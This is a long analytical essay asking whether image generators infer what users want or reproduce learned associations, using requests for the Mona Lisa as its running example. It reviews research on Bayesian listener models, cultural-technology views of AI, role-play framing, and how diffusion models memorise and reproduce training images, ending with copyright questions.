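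*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out the usual form of the theory, which begins with a listener who takes words literally and asks which situations make them true. This doesn't work for a request such as "just the painting please", which is neither true nor false. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) deals with a similar problem by replacing truth with the norms of the speech act, so that the theory can cover acts such as reading aloud. For an image request, it is simpler to let $r$ stand for the picture the user wants and estimate directly how likely a user who wants that picture would be to type the words.

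In an invented example, a user asks for the Mona Lisa, and the first picture shows the painting on a museum wall. The user then types "just the painting please".

| What the user wants | Prior | Chance of typing these words | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flat reproduction | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.94 |
| The museum scene | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| A new picture in its manner | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

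The products add up to 0.32, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior, or revised probability (the column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding). The odds in favour of the flat reproduction have risen from 3:2 to 15:1. Most of this increase comes from the 0.05 for the museum scene, which is low because someone who wanted that scene already had it and would hardly complain.

These figures are guesses, and the answer depends on them. Someone hoping for a new portrait in Leonardo's style might also want to get rid of the wall. If that person were just as likely to type the words as someone who wanted the reproduction, the posterior would be 0.14 for a new picture and would fall to 0.82 for the reproduction.

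The first picture matters as much as the words for inferring what the user wants. If it had already been a flat reproduction, a user who wanted one would have had little reason to write again. The same four words would then suggest that the user wanted something else, perhaps a version without the frame.

### Matching the formula without using it

If a system returned the flat painting in this example, its output would fit the formula, but that would not show that the system had estimated anything about the user. Post-training may well include many corrections such as "just the dog please" or "only the logo", each made after a picture with too much in it and followed by a plainer one that a rater approved. A system that had learned to associate such corrections with plainer pictures would also return the flat painting. If the association also depended on the previous picture, the system could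 even respond differently when the first picture was already flat.

The Rational Speech Acts model was not meant to settle this question. Scontras and colleagues warn that it describes the problem speakers and listeners solve and, by design, leaves open how they solve it. People in the experiment could have bet as the formula predicts without multiplying any probabilities. The equation in Xie and colleagues has a similar limitation. It follows from the rules of probability, so it would hold for any system whose predictions fitted the training distribution perfectly, even an impossibly large table of stored answers.

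Researchers do sometimes conclude that a model is performing inference. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a transformer's estimates in a statistical problem came remarkably close to the exact Bayesian ones, and concludes that the model "indeed performs approximate Bayesian inference". This is good evidence that the model's answers are close to the Bayesian ones, but weaker evidence that it reached them by Bayesian inference.

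Defenders of intent inference can reply that there are too many possible combinations of first picture, conversation and correction for a model to have stored an association for each, so a model that handles new combinations well must have some general way of weighing them. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers estimated the hidden quantities behind sets of data. In a single pass, they often matched slow, established Bayesian methods, and they often stayed close when the new data differed in kind from the training data. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because training does the heavy computation once and each later answer needs little. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) does more to rule out stored answers, using a test in which the exact probabilities are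 known and memorisation is computationally infeasible.

This reply seems right but limited. It rules out a list of stored pairs, but not a collection of rough rules that works on most new cases, which the shortest-route taxi models appear to have had. Hidden quantities in a statistical problem are also very different from a person's wishes.

A flight-booking task by Qiu and colleagues comes closer. A simulated user has unstated preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and an assistant must infer them from the flights the user chooses over several rounds. The assistant is compared with an exact Bayesian one. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses the task to compare training a language model on an oracle's signal with training it on the Bayesian assistant's. Because the user's preferences are hidden,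 a model cannot succeed by learning one favourite kind of flight, which partly answers the objection about fixed streets. However, the task involves only four numerical features, far fewer than the things a person might want from a picture.

There is also evidence against the Bayesian account. Suppose a forecaster gives a coin a 70 per cent chance of landing heads, then imagines more tosses drawn from that forecast. Single imagined results may move the forecast up or down, but the tosses contain no new information, so a Bayesian's average forecast must stay at 70 per cent. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for it in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* According to *AutoElicit* (2024), they found violations and argued that in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian.

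That result counts against the claim that language models follow Bayes' rule exactly. It counts much less against the claim that they infer intentions, since a listener can estimate a speaker's wishes poorly and still act on the estimate. Intent inference depends on whether the estimate affects the output, as the estimate of the author did in Andreas's encyclopedia network.

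## The view that the two explanations are not rivals

Learned association and intent inference may be compatible explanations. A system might need a stored picture to give people what they want. A learned association might also be a good guide to people's wishes, even if the system never estimates them. And it may be useful to talk about what a chatbot "thinks you want" without deciding how the chatbot works. Different people make these claims, and one could be right even if the others are wrong.

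### Memory in the service of intent

*Between Copyright and Computer Science* (Desai and Riedl, 2024) describes training a language model as making it better at predicting the next word. The model can improve by generalising, which means learning patterns that apply to new cases, or by memorising. Generalising helps it answer a question about what would happen to a cat on Pluto, which the training data may never discuss, but it must memorise Alexander Hamilton's birthplace because no general principle implies it. Desai and Riedl say that the two work "hand-in-hand". A good answer about the cat combines memorised facts about Pluto with general knowledge of how cats cope with cold.

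They apply this to the Mona Lisa only in a footnote, which says that a system asked for a new image containing the painting will probably need to have memorised it. Their article does not otherwise discuss image generators, but the reasoning applies well to them. General knowledge of Renaissance portraits might give a model a seated woman with folded hands in front of a landscape, but not this woman's face or the bridge behind her shoulder. Someone who asks for the painting by name wants those details, so a system that had not stored them would have to look them up, however well it had interpreted the request.

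Desai and Riedl use "memorisation" more broadly than Cooper and Grimmelmann do. Thousands of documents give Hamilton's birthplace in different words, and a model can learn the fact without being able to reproduce much of any one of them. A user who asks for the Mona Lisa wants the picture itself, so even memorisation in Cooper and Grimmelmann's narrower sense would give them what they want.

A model can also learn to generalise while memorising less. Desai and Riedl suggest training on books with every fifth page missing, so that a model learns how the language works but cannot reproduce the whole book. They cite an experiment by Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues in which randomly leaving out some of the training text reduced word-for-word copying without harming the model's general performance. How much a model should memorise therefore depends on what its developer wants to build. A company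 whose customers ask for famous paintings has a reason to let the model memorise them, which fits Authors Alliance's presumption that the companies permitted it. But the company would be making that decision about customers in general, before any of them typed a request.

The argument from memory is therefore sound but proves less than it might seem to. A system can need memory to satisfy a user's wish even if the wish has no influence on what it retrieves. Stable Diffusion, for example, had memorized the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz and produced it in response to her name, whether or not the user wanted that particular photograph.

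### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print, libraries and markets, all of which let people use information that other people have gathered. They think it is a mistake to treat the models primarily as intelligent agents. In their example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

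The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, explains the mechanism in a blog post. According to Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, "prompting is conditioning". A model of text and images estimates which pictures accompany which words, and its response to a prompt is a sample from the pictures that would accompany those words. If $x$ is a picture and $w$ is a set of words, the captions in the training data give

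$$P_{\text{caption}}(x \mid w) \propto P_{\text{caption}}(w \mid x)\,P_{\text{caption}}(x)$$

Here $P_{\text{caption}}(x)$ is how often people publish the picture, and $P_{\text{caption}}(w \mid x)$ is how likely they are to describe it in those words. What people want when they type the words is a different quantity:

$$P_{\text{request}}(x \mid w) \propto P_{\text{request}}(w \mid x)\,P_{\text{request}}(x)$$

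$P_{\text{request}}(x)$ is how often users want the picture $x$, and $P_{\text{request}}(w \mid x)$ is how likely someone who wants it is to type the words $w$. Training on captions teaches the model the distribution of captions, while satisfying users depends on the distribution of requests.

Anticipating what a user wants and reproducing learned associations often produce similar results when users share a culture with the people who captioned the training pictures. Those people generally chose captions that others would recognise, and users now request the Mona Lisa by the same name, so the probability of the words given the picture is similar for both groups. People also tend to publish pictures that others like to see, so the most common pictures are often popular requests. A model can therefore give most users what they want by reproducing the learned association, without estimating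 what any particular user wants.

Cetinic (2022), in *The Myth of Culturally Agnostic AI Models*, gives the example of "Starry night", which suggests Van Gogh's painting in the Western art tradition. Copies of the painting on posters, T-shirts and stickers strengthen the link in the training data. Cetinic compared Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's DALL·E 2, whose developers had tried to prevent copying by removing images that appeared many times. Stable Diffusion kept the association between the title and the painting, while DALL·E 2's images followed the words more literally. A user who typed "Starry night" into both systems presumably wanted the same thing each time, so the difference came from the developers' choices rather than the user. The comparison rests on a handful of examples, and the two systems differed in other ways, but it shows how an association can involve both shared culture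 and copying. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, call the two "structurally intertwined" when a prompt is a famous title.

### Where a shared culture stops helping

If this account is right, the association should be a poor guide wherever the two distributions differ, such as when a user wants something unusual. Suppose that 90 of every 100 people who type "Mona Lisa" want the painting and the other 10 want a parody. A system that always returns the painting will satisfy 90 per cent of its users and so appear to understand what people want. But it will fail the other 10 per cent, including those who made it clear earlier in the conversation that they wanted a parody.

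Farrell and colleagues likewise expect models to be most accurate in situations most common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi attribute this to the aim of doing well on average, which improves performance in common situations but worsens it in rare ones. They add that a model may give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar.

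The essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* describes how the author's brother gave Claude samples of his emails so that it could learn to write like him. Claude summarised his style as "clear, concise, professional language" and then wrote emails that sounded like Spock from *Star Trek*. The summary would fit many people and left out whatever was particular to him. This is only an anecdote, and the author blames a lack of training for this task, but it is the sort of failure that the cultural account predicts.

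Images are also likely to differ from what the user wanted when the user and the caption writers come from different cultures, because they may use the same words for different things. Cetinic prompted both image systems with "Songs of faith and devotion". Stable Diffusion produced mostly Christian imagery. DALL·E 2 produced mostly what Cetinic calls "eastern-centric" pictures, probably because OpenAI had tried to correct a Western bias. Neither system had any information about the user's religion. The phrase is also the title of a Depeche Mode album, so some users would have wanted neither kind of picture.

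Altered requests are harder to predict. Few captions, if any, describe the Mona Lisa with her eyes closed, so a model must rely on captions it treats as similar. Shalizi calls this smoothing, and points out that it also determines which differences the model ignores. Her eyes will stay open if the model treats the altered request as nearly the same as the plain one, and will close if it gives enough weight to other pictures of people with closed eyes. The cultural account gives a reason to expect difficulty where one picture dominates, but no estimate of how much.

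Shalizi would not accept that this account is neutral between the two explanations, because he denies that the models have beliefs, desires or intentions, or even goals in the sense that a thermostat has one. However, a system doesn't need intentions of its own to estimate somebody else's. A spam filter estimates whether the sender of an email is trying to cheat people, though nobody thinks the filter has intentions. Smoothing might lead a model to treat two conversations as similar because the users want the same thing, although their words differ. That would count as intent inference as defined here, and it would still be conditioning.

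Shalizi recognises in a footnote that post-training further complicates his description. *Taking LLMs Seriously* gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT for plausible news articles from 2030 and cannot tell whether the answer extrapolates from real news, draws on science fiction or reflects training that rewarded helpful-sounding text. A user looking at a faithful Mona Lisa has much the same difficulty telling what produced it.

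### Role-play and the intentional stance

Another way to avoid the dispute is to ask when it is useful to talk about intent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term *intentional stance* for interpreting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it were a rational agent. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives everyday examples, such as saying that a phone "thinks we're in the car park". Such talk is harmless because people know it is shorthand.

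Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, does not extend this defence to claims such as "Gemini knew I only wanted the painting". He imagines a simple question-answering system, BOT, which tells a woman called Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Under the intentional stance, Alice can loosely say that BOT knew this. But Shanahan denies that BOT knows a person is asking, or has any understanding of what she wants to know.

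If people think of a chatbot as playing a role, they can say that the character is trying to please them without saying so of the model. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that a developer can turn a language model into a chatbot by putting hidden text before the user's first message. The text introduces a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as the assistant plausibly would. A helpful character tries to give people what they want, so the replies will often suit the user.

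Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes or no until the player gives up and asks what the object was. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers, because it had never settled on one. A chatbot's explanation of its own picture deserves similar caution. If a user asks why it left out the museum wall, "I thought you only wanted the painting" is what a helpful assistant would say, and the chatbot may have come up with that reason after finishing the picture. The researchers note that a chatbot could avoid the problem by recording an object in a hidden monologue. Current models that reason in writing before they answer can do this, so the game is a less reliable demonstration than it was in 2023.

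Shanahan and colleagues say there is "no need to take a stance" on whether a model represents its characters internally. That is reasonable for a paper about vocabulary, but another of their examples shows why the question still matters. A chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. To cheat them both, the chatbot has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so its output has to depend on what each customer knows. The model might do this through associations with what each customer has said or by estimating what each believes, and "role-play" describes both equally well.

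The role-play account also concerns only models without post-training, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how far the metaphor applies after that training. It suits the chat model in an image service better than the image generator, which doesn't play a character.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that his earlier paper was about the proper use of words, not about what models ultimately are. Talk of belief fits best in situations like walking over to a pot to check whether it is full, which a simple chatbot like BOT cannot do. Such talk becomes more appropriate as systems gain sight, tools and the ability to act. Current image services can inspect an uploaded picture, and some can search the web, so by his standard they need fewer caveats than BOT did.

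### The questions that remain factual

The two explanations are compatible when a user simply asks for the Mona Lisa. A system can return the picture because it has stored it, because a shared culture ties the name to it, and because the user wants it, all at the same time. Within a single service, a chat model could estimate that the user wants a flat reproduction, and an image generator could produce it from memory.

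The agreement ends when the wish and the association point to different pictures. If a user asks for closed eyes and gets open ones, it is no help to say that memory serves intent, because in this case it has got in the way. Nor does one such failure rule out intent inference, since a chat model might pass on the wish correctly to a generator that cannot draw it. A success is ambiguous too, because the words "eyes closed" have associations of their own. Deciding between the explanations takes evidence of several kinds, on questions that a choice of vocabulary cannot settle:

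1. **Is the picture stored?** The answer does not depend on what courts decide about the legal status of stored copies. A model that has memorised the painting could still infer intent. If it has not, the faithful pictures may come from looser associations or from a search.
2. **Does the picture yield to altered requests?** A strong association predicts that familiar details will persist after the user has asked for something else. Intent inference predicts that they will change, provided the generator can draw the result.
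3. **Does written output go beyond recitation?** Language models may repeat a well-known text or solution when a user has changed the problem, or they may adapt to the change. Adapting would rule out recitation, but not rough rules like those of the taxi models.
4. **Is there a representation of the user that changes the output?** Altering such a representation while leaving the request as it was is the most direct test of intent inference. A shared culture alone gives no reason to expect the response to change to match.

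## How a famous painting comes to be memorised

A diffusion model is trained to estimate the noise in pictures, not to store them. Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the clean picture underneath. But when the training set is finite, the best possible estimates are mixtures of training pictures, and a model that always made these estimates could only reproduce pictures from its training set. So diffusion models' ability to make new pictures needs explaining as much as their occasional copying does.

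### The perfect denoiser

Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, work out what the best estimates are. Let the training pictures be $x_1, \dots, x_N$, each a long list of pixel values, and let $\sigma$ be the amount of noise. In the simplest version, the best estimate of the clean picture behind a noisy picture $z$ is

$$D(z, \sigma) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\, x_n, \qquad w_n = \frac{e^{-|z - x_n|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} e^{-|z - x_\ell|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}$$

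Here $|z - x_n|$ is the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two pictures. The estimate is an average of all the training pictures, with the most weight on those closest to $z$. Each weight $w_n$ is the probability that $z$ is a noisy version of $x_n$ rather than of some other training picture.

Generation starts from pure noise, where $\sigma$ is so large that differences in distance hardly matter and the estimate is a blurred average of the whole training set. Small differences matter more as the noise falls. Suppose the squared distance from $z$ is 100 for one picture and 104 for another, and ignore the rest. The nearer picture has a weight of 0.505 at $\sigma = 10$, 0.88 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.9997 at $\sigma = 0.5$. When the noise has almost gone, one training picture has nearly all the weight, so the estimate is that picture. Baptista and colleagues prove that a model using these perfect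 estimates returns its training pictures, and the same happens when it works from a prompt.

Every copy of a picture has its own term in the sum. Suppose $z$ is equally close to the Mona Lisa and to another portrait. If the training set contains each once, each has a weight of 1/2. If it contains 1,000 identical copies of the Mona Lisa and one of the other portrait, the Mona Lisa's combined weight is 1000/1001, or about 99.9 per cent.

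A heavily duplicated picture has its biggest advantage at the start, while the image is still mostly noise and could become almost anything. To match the copies, the other portrait needs a squared distance that is smaller by $2\sigma^2 \ln 1000$, or about $13.8\sigma^2$. This gap is about 1,380 when $\sigma = 10$ but only about 3.5 when $\sigma = 0.5$.

### Why most pictures are new

Real networks don't reach the perfect estimates. Baptista and colleagues study two common reasons for this. The network may have too few parameters to fit the training set exactly, or developers may stop training before it does. Bonnaire and colleagues argued in 2025 that a network learns to make good new images well before it starts to memorise, and that this gap grows with the size of the training set.

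Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, trained diffusion models on increasingly large sets of small pictures and found that the models shifted from copying training pictures to producing new images. They classed an image as memorised if it matched a training picture and also appeared repeatedly in the output. With large training sets, most images matched neither a training picture nor another output. With medium-sized sets, the models repeatedly produced some images that were not in the training data. One was a shirt with a single sleeve, although the training set had many shirts with two sleeves or none.

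Kadkhodaie and colleagues, and Kamb and Ganguli, suggest that these networks also produce new pictures because they favour local structure. If a network fills in each small patch based mostly on the area around it, it can combine an eye from one training picture with a collar from another. The perfect denoiser cannot do this, because it gives each training picture a single weight that applies to the whole picture. The one-sleeved shirt looks like a mistake caused by handling the two sides of a shirt separately, though Pham and colleagues do not test that explanation.

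A large training set, limited network capacity and working patch by patch do little to prevent a famous painting from being memorised. If the training set has 1,000 copies of the Mona Lisa, an error on it counts 1,000 times in the total error that training tries to reduce, so even a network with limited capacity benefits from using some of it on the painting. Working patch by patch doesn't help much because in pictures captioned "Mona Lisa" the patch next to her left eye is nearly always the same. The full training set may contain billions of pictures, but the ones with that caption are so alike that they act more like a very small training set.

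These formulas describe diffusion models, but the current ChatGPT and Gemini generators may predict image tokens instead. The argument about copies probably still applies, since a model that predicts tokens also lowers its error by learning a sequence that appears thousands of times in its training data. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found memorisation in token-predicting image generators too.

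### What the prompt adds

Many diffusion models exaggerate the effect of the prompt so that their pictures match it more closely. The usual method is classifier-free guidance. During training, the developers sometimes leave out the caption, so that the same network learns to estimate the noise with a prompt or without one. When somebody requests a picture, the network makes both estimates at every step and combines them:

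$$\epsilon_g = \epsilon_\varnothing + g\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the estimate with the prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the estimate without it, and $g$ is the guidance scale, which is greater than 1. The same rule applies to the estimates of the finished picture.

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains how guidance contributes to copying. If the model has learned a caption and its picture very well, it can estimate the picture from the caption alone at the first step, when its input is pure noise. Without the caption, it can only estimate something close to the average training picture. Guidance then multiplies the difference between the two estimates.

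Suppose a spot on the Mona Lisa's cheek has a brightness of 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average for that spot across the training set is 0.50. With $g = 7.5$, the value that Kim and colleagues used, the guided estimate is 0.50 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.80. This is an exaggeration of the painting and not yet a copy. (The models they tested work on a compressed form of the picture rather than on its pixels, but the arithmetic is the same.)

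The following steps correct this exaggeration. Each step moves the noisy picture only part of the way towards the guided estimate, and the network then makes both new estimates from the result. Because that picture already partly resembles the Mona Lisa, the estimate made without the prompt also moves towards the painting. Once both estimates of the spot reach 0.54, there is no difference to multiply, so the guided estimate is also 0.54.

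Kim and colleagues checked this account on two versions of Stable Diffusion and a related model. For the first version, they generated 20 images from the caption of each of 446 training pictures. They counted a caption as memorised if at least one of its images scored above 0.7 on a standard measure of copying, and 135 captions met this threshold. For those captions, the estimate with the prompt was already closer to the training picture at the first step and stayed closer throughout. For most of the process, the estimates with and without the prompt also differed more than they did for ordinary captions, and then they converged.

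The theory assumes that the network's estimates are the best possible given its data, which real networks only approximate. It also starts from a pair that the model has already learned very well, so it explains how the model reproduces a memorised picture but not how the model came to memorise it. For a famous painting, the obvious explanation is that the training data contains many copies.

Guidance can both serve the user and encourage copying. Developers use it because people want pictures that match their words, but when those words lead to a memorised picture, it pushes the output more strongly towards a copy. In the standard form, the guidance scale is a fixed setting, so it does not depend on what the user hoped for.

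### The search for copies

Two early studies established that these models copy training pictures. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) counted a picture as containing a copy if an object in its foreground or background appeared identically in a training picture, apart from minor changes such as flipping or cropping. Models trained on 300 and 3,000 photographs of celebrities both produced complete copies. A model trained on the whole collection of about 30,000 produced faces that were very similar, but not identical, to those in the training photographs.

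Stable Diffusion trained on more than two billion pictures and still copied some of them, although that result suggests that large training sets prevent copying. Some of its images combined foreground and background objects it had memorised. Somepalli and colleagues compared its output with only 12 million of the training pictures, about 0.6 per cent, so they probably missed many copies.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a stricter test and a much larger search. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 images from each caption with different random noise, 175 million images in total. Different noise normally produces different pictures, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers treated them as likely copies and compared them with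 the original.

Carlini and colleagues found 94 copies by measuring distance and another 13 by eye. Most of these pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, though the search deliberately favoured duplicated pictures. They also tested Imagen, a larger model from Google, and 16 small models that they trained themselves on halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures.

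| Model | What the researchers tried | Training pictures recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures | 107 | 0.03% |
| Stable Diffusion | The 10,000 most unusual pictures | 0 | 0% |
| Imagen | Captions of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures | 23 | 2.3% |
| Imagen | The 500 most unusual pictures | 3 | 0.6% |
| Small CIFAR-10 models | About a million images without prompts | 1,280 | 2.5% of the collection |

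As the first row shows, the search recovered only about one in 3,300 of even the most duplicated pictures. Duplication makes memorisation much more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Carlini and colleagues think Imagen memorised more because it had greater capacity and trained for longer on fewer pictures. The researchers chose captions likely to produce copies, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users get one.

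One of their failed cases helps explain why the Mona Lisa is memorised. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was easy to recognise but not close to any single training photograph. The model had learned his name from many different photographs, so it produced the features they share. Copies of the Mona Lisa all show the same picture, so learning what they share means learning the picture itself.

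### Partial copies, and copies that are hard to remove

Di and colleagues looked for copying in parts of an image. Their method, FB-Mem, separates the main subject of each picture from its background. It compares a generated picture with a training picture as a whole, then compares their subjects, then their backgrounds. A generated picture of the woman from the Mona Lisa in front of a new landscape would count as foreground memorisation, though comparing only whole pictures might miss it.

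One study used 500 captions that earlier researchers had found to produce copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. Images generated from one caption often matched several different training pictures, and with 20 images per caption, the number of matches reached 17. The captions fell into groups with related subjects, such as a flooring company. The link between these captions and the training pictures is looser than the link between a title and a single painting.

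The researchers then tried methods for removing memorised pictures by changing the model. Most of these methods removed more than 90 per cent of the complete copies, but copied foregrounds often remained. When Di and colleagues gave the same captions to the newer Stable Diffusion 3, they saw little memorisation, though they point out that it may have memorised different pictures.

It is also doubtful whether the complete copies had really gone. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda, which are meant to find and switch off the parts of the network responsible for a copy. Before pruning, Stable Diffusion 1.4 could reproduce 98 per cent of a set of memorised pictures from their captions. NeMo reduced this to 20 per cent and Wanda to zero.

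A model turns a prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers that steers the denoising. Kowalczuk and colleagues kept the pruned models unchanged and adjusted the embedding in small steps to find one that would reproduce a memorised picture. With up to 50 steps, they recovered 99 per cent of the pictures from models pruned with NeMo and 72 per cent from models pruned with Wanda. So pruning had mostly broken the link between the caption and the picture, but the model could still make the picture.

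There is good evidence that most of the detail in the recovered copies came from the model. The search used the original picture as its target, so it could have put the picture into the embedding itself. But when the researchers ran the same search for training pictures that the model had not memorised, it recovered almost none of them. Forcing the model to reproduce an unmemorised picture took more than 500 steps.

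The memories also did not seem to be stored in any one place. Quite different embeddings could produce the same picture through different activity in the network, and the two pruning methods picked out different weights for it. Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success when they retrained the whole model against the embeddings that brought the pictures back. A developer who wanted to stop a generator from reproducing the Mona Lisa would therefore have to do more than block its name or delete a few weights.

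All of this concerns an old model, which Kowalczuk and colleagues chose because it is the only one with a large public list of memorised captions. They note that developers of newer models select their training pictures more carefully and remove duplicates, which reduces memorisation. It is uncertain how much this affects the Mona Lisa, because removing duplicates gets rid of nearly identical files but may leave photographs of the painting on a wall, on a mug or behind a tourist's head.

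### Attribution decay

If copies are rare, perhaps most generated pictures depend very little on any particular training picture. The MIT study mentioned earlier, which left out one artist at a time, supports this. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) found that leaving out an item has less effect as the training set grows, which they call "attribution decay".

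Running the test by training a new model for each omitted item would take far too long with a large training set. Dai and Gifford instead built each model from several smaller diffusion models and averaged their estimates, an approach they had introduced in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). They trained a different combination of these components on each item. With four components and two for each item, for example, there are six combinations. To leave out an item, the researchers switch off the two components that trained on it. Every other item still has at least one working component, because no two items share the same pair. With 20 components and 10 for each item, there are 184,756 combinations, so the method scales very well.

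They trained 24 of these composite models on 256 to 162,770 pictures from seven public collections of digits, clothes, objects, faces and art. For each generated picture, they kept the prompt and random noise the same, left out each item in turn, and recorded the largest change. An item was a single picture in 16 of the models, every picture of one person in six, and every picture by one artist in two.

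The largest change shrank with more training data in all three cases. Dai and Gifford illustrate this with two generated artworks. The first came from a model trained on 1,336 works, and its nearest match in the training set was *Man in Prayer*, a painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Leaving out all of Campin's work changed the picture considerably. The second came from a model trained on 50,000 works, and its nearest match was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones. Leaving out all of Jones's work made little difference, so the resemblance was weak evidence of where the picture came from.

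The effect also appeared in a comparison of 1,282 ordinary diffusion models trained from scratch on sets of 256 and 1,024 digits. It persisted when a fixed proportion of the data was left out rather than a single item, so it can't be explained simply by one picture being a smaller share of a larger set. It also appeared in models that took text prompts, although those models made faces, not famous works of art.

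A generated Mona Lisa may still depend on the original. Dai and Gifford warn that a model with a vast training set can produce a picture that depends on a single training item, and cite evidence that large models make near-identical copies about once in a million images. They suspect that attribution decay happens because the same features appear in many training pictures, so removing one picture has little effect on the model. The Mona Lisa is an extreme case because the whole picture appears in the data many times.

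In the earlier example, 1,000 copies of the painting competed with one equally close portrait. If we remove one copy, the painting's weight falls from 1000/1001 to 999/1000, a change of about one part in a million. The output would stay the same whichever copy we removed, so by Dai and Gifford's test the picture would not be attributable to any single file, although it might be a near-perfect copy of hundreds of them. If we remove all 1,000 copies, the painting's weight falls to zero and the perfect denoiser returns the other portrait.

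The test therefore depends on what counts as one item. For the Mona Lisa, the useful item is every picture that shows the painting. Grouping by artist would not collect these, because the copies on the web come from photographers, souvenir shops, advertisers and people making jokes. Dai made a similar point about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* in The Art Newspaper article *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026). He called such cases speculative, but said a model might still produce something like the painting after all of Hockney's work was removed, if traces of it remained in the training data. Parodies of the Mona Lisa must be at least as common as parodies of Hockney.

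Nobody appears to have run the second test on a named masterpiece in a large commercial model. The test may be getting easier, because a method called *GUDA* estimates the effect of leaving a whole group of pictures out of the training data by briefly training the finished model further. But researchers would still have to find all the pictures that show the painting.

### Whether the painting is in the model

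Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a memorised work is in the model, and argue that such a model may count as a copy of the work in copyright law. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, reply that getting a work out of a model does not show that the model contained a copy, because the user may have contributed to the result. The user starts the process and chooses the prompt, which may already contain a lot of information.

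Haviv and colleagues describe how researchers got passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of a language model by giving it other passages of the book, and how Getty Images, a photograph agency, got its trademark out of Stable Diffusion by imitating the wording of its own captions. Scientists can also reconstruct what somebody has seen from a brain scan, but few people would conclude that the brain contains a copy of the picture. The programs that reconstruct the picture have learned from many natural images and fill in what the scan leaves out. Haviv and colleagues add that an encrypted file arguably isn't a copy of anything if nobody has the key, although all the information is there.

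This argument is much weaker for the Mona Lisa. Anyone who knows the title can write "Generate an image of da Vinci's Mona Lisa", which has 41 characters, enough to identify the painting but far too few to describe her face. If the output matches the original closely and the system did not search the web, nearly all the detail must have come from the model. Unlike with the brain scan, no second program fills in the gaps, because the model that holds the information also draws the picture.

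The argument works better for a search like the one in *Finding DoRI*, which used the original picture to find an embedding that no ordinary user would type. Even there, the same search failed on pictures that the model had not memorised, which suggests that the user contributed little. A successful extraction is not enough by itself, as Haviv and colleagues say, but comparing results on memorised and unmemorised pictures can show how much the model contributed.

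Their claims about the law are better supported. They say that under American law, copying infringes copyright only if the work is protected, somebody has reproduced it in the legal sense, and no exception such as fair use applies. The Mona Lisa is not protected, so a model could memorise it perfectly without infringing copyright. Whether memorisation amounts to an unlawful copy therefore depends on the work and on what people do with it.

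Courts have disagreed on whether a model can contain copies of its training data. In GEMA v OpenAI, a case about song lyrics, a German court accepted that a model can contain copies of works it has memorised. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the English High Court decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs. Both were first-instance rulings in November 2025, so neither settles the question.

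The image generator described here works from random noise, a guidance scale and an embedding of the prompt. The user's purpose can therefore affect the image only through the prompt, whether the user or a chat model wrote it. That purpose may still help a court decide who is responsible for a copy.

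## What happens when the request departs from the famous picture

The table sets out what learned association and intent inference predict for five requests, starting with the plain one, where they agree.

| Request | If learned association explains the output | If the system infers intent |
|---|---|---|
| "The Mona Lisa" | The painting | The painting |
| A description of the picture, without its name | The painting, if those words often accompany it | The painting, if the description is detailed enough to show that the user means it |
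| "The Mona Lisa, but frowning" | The smile tends to survive | A frown, with little else changed |
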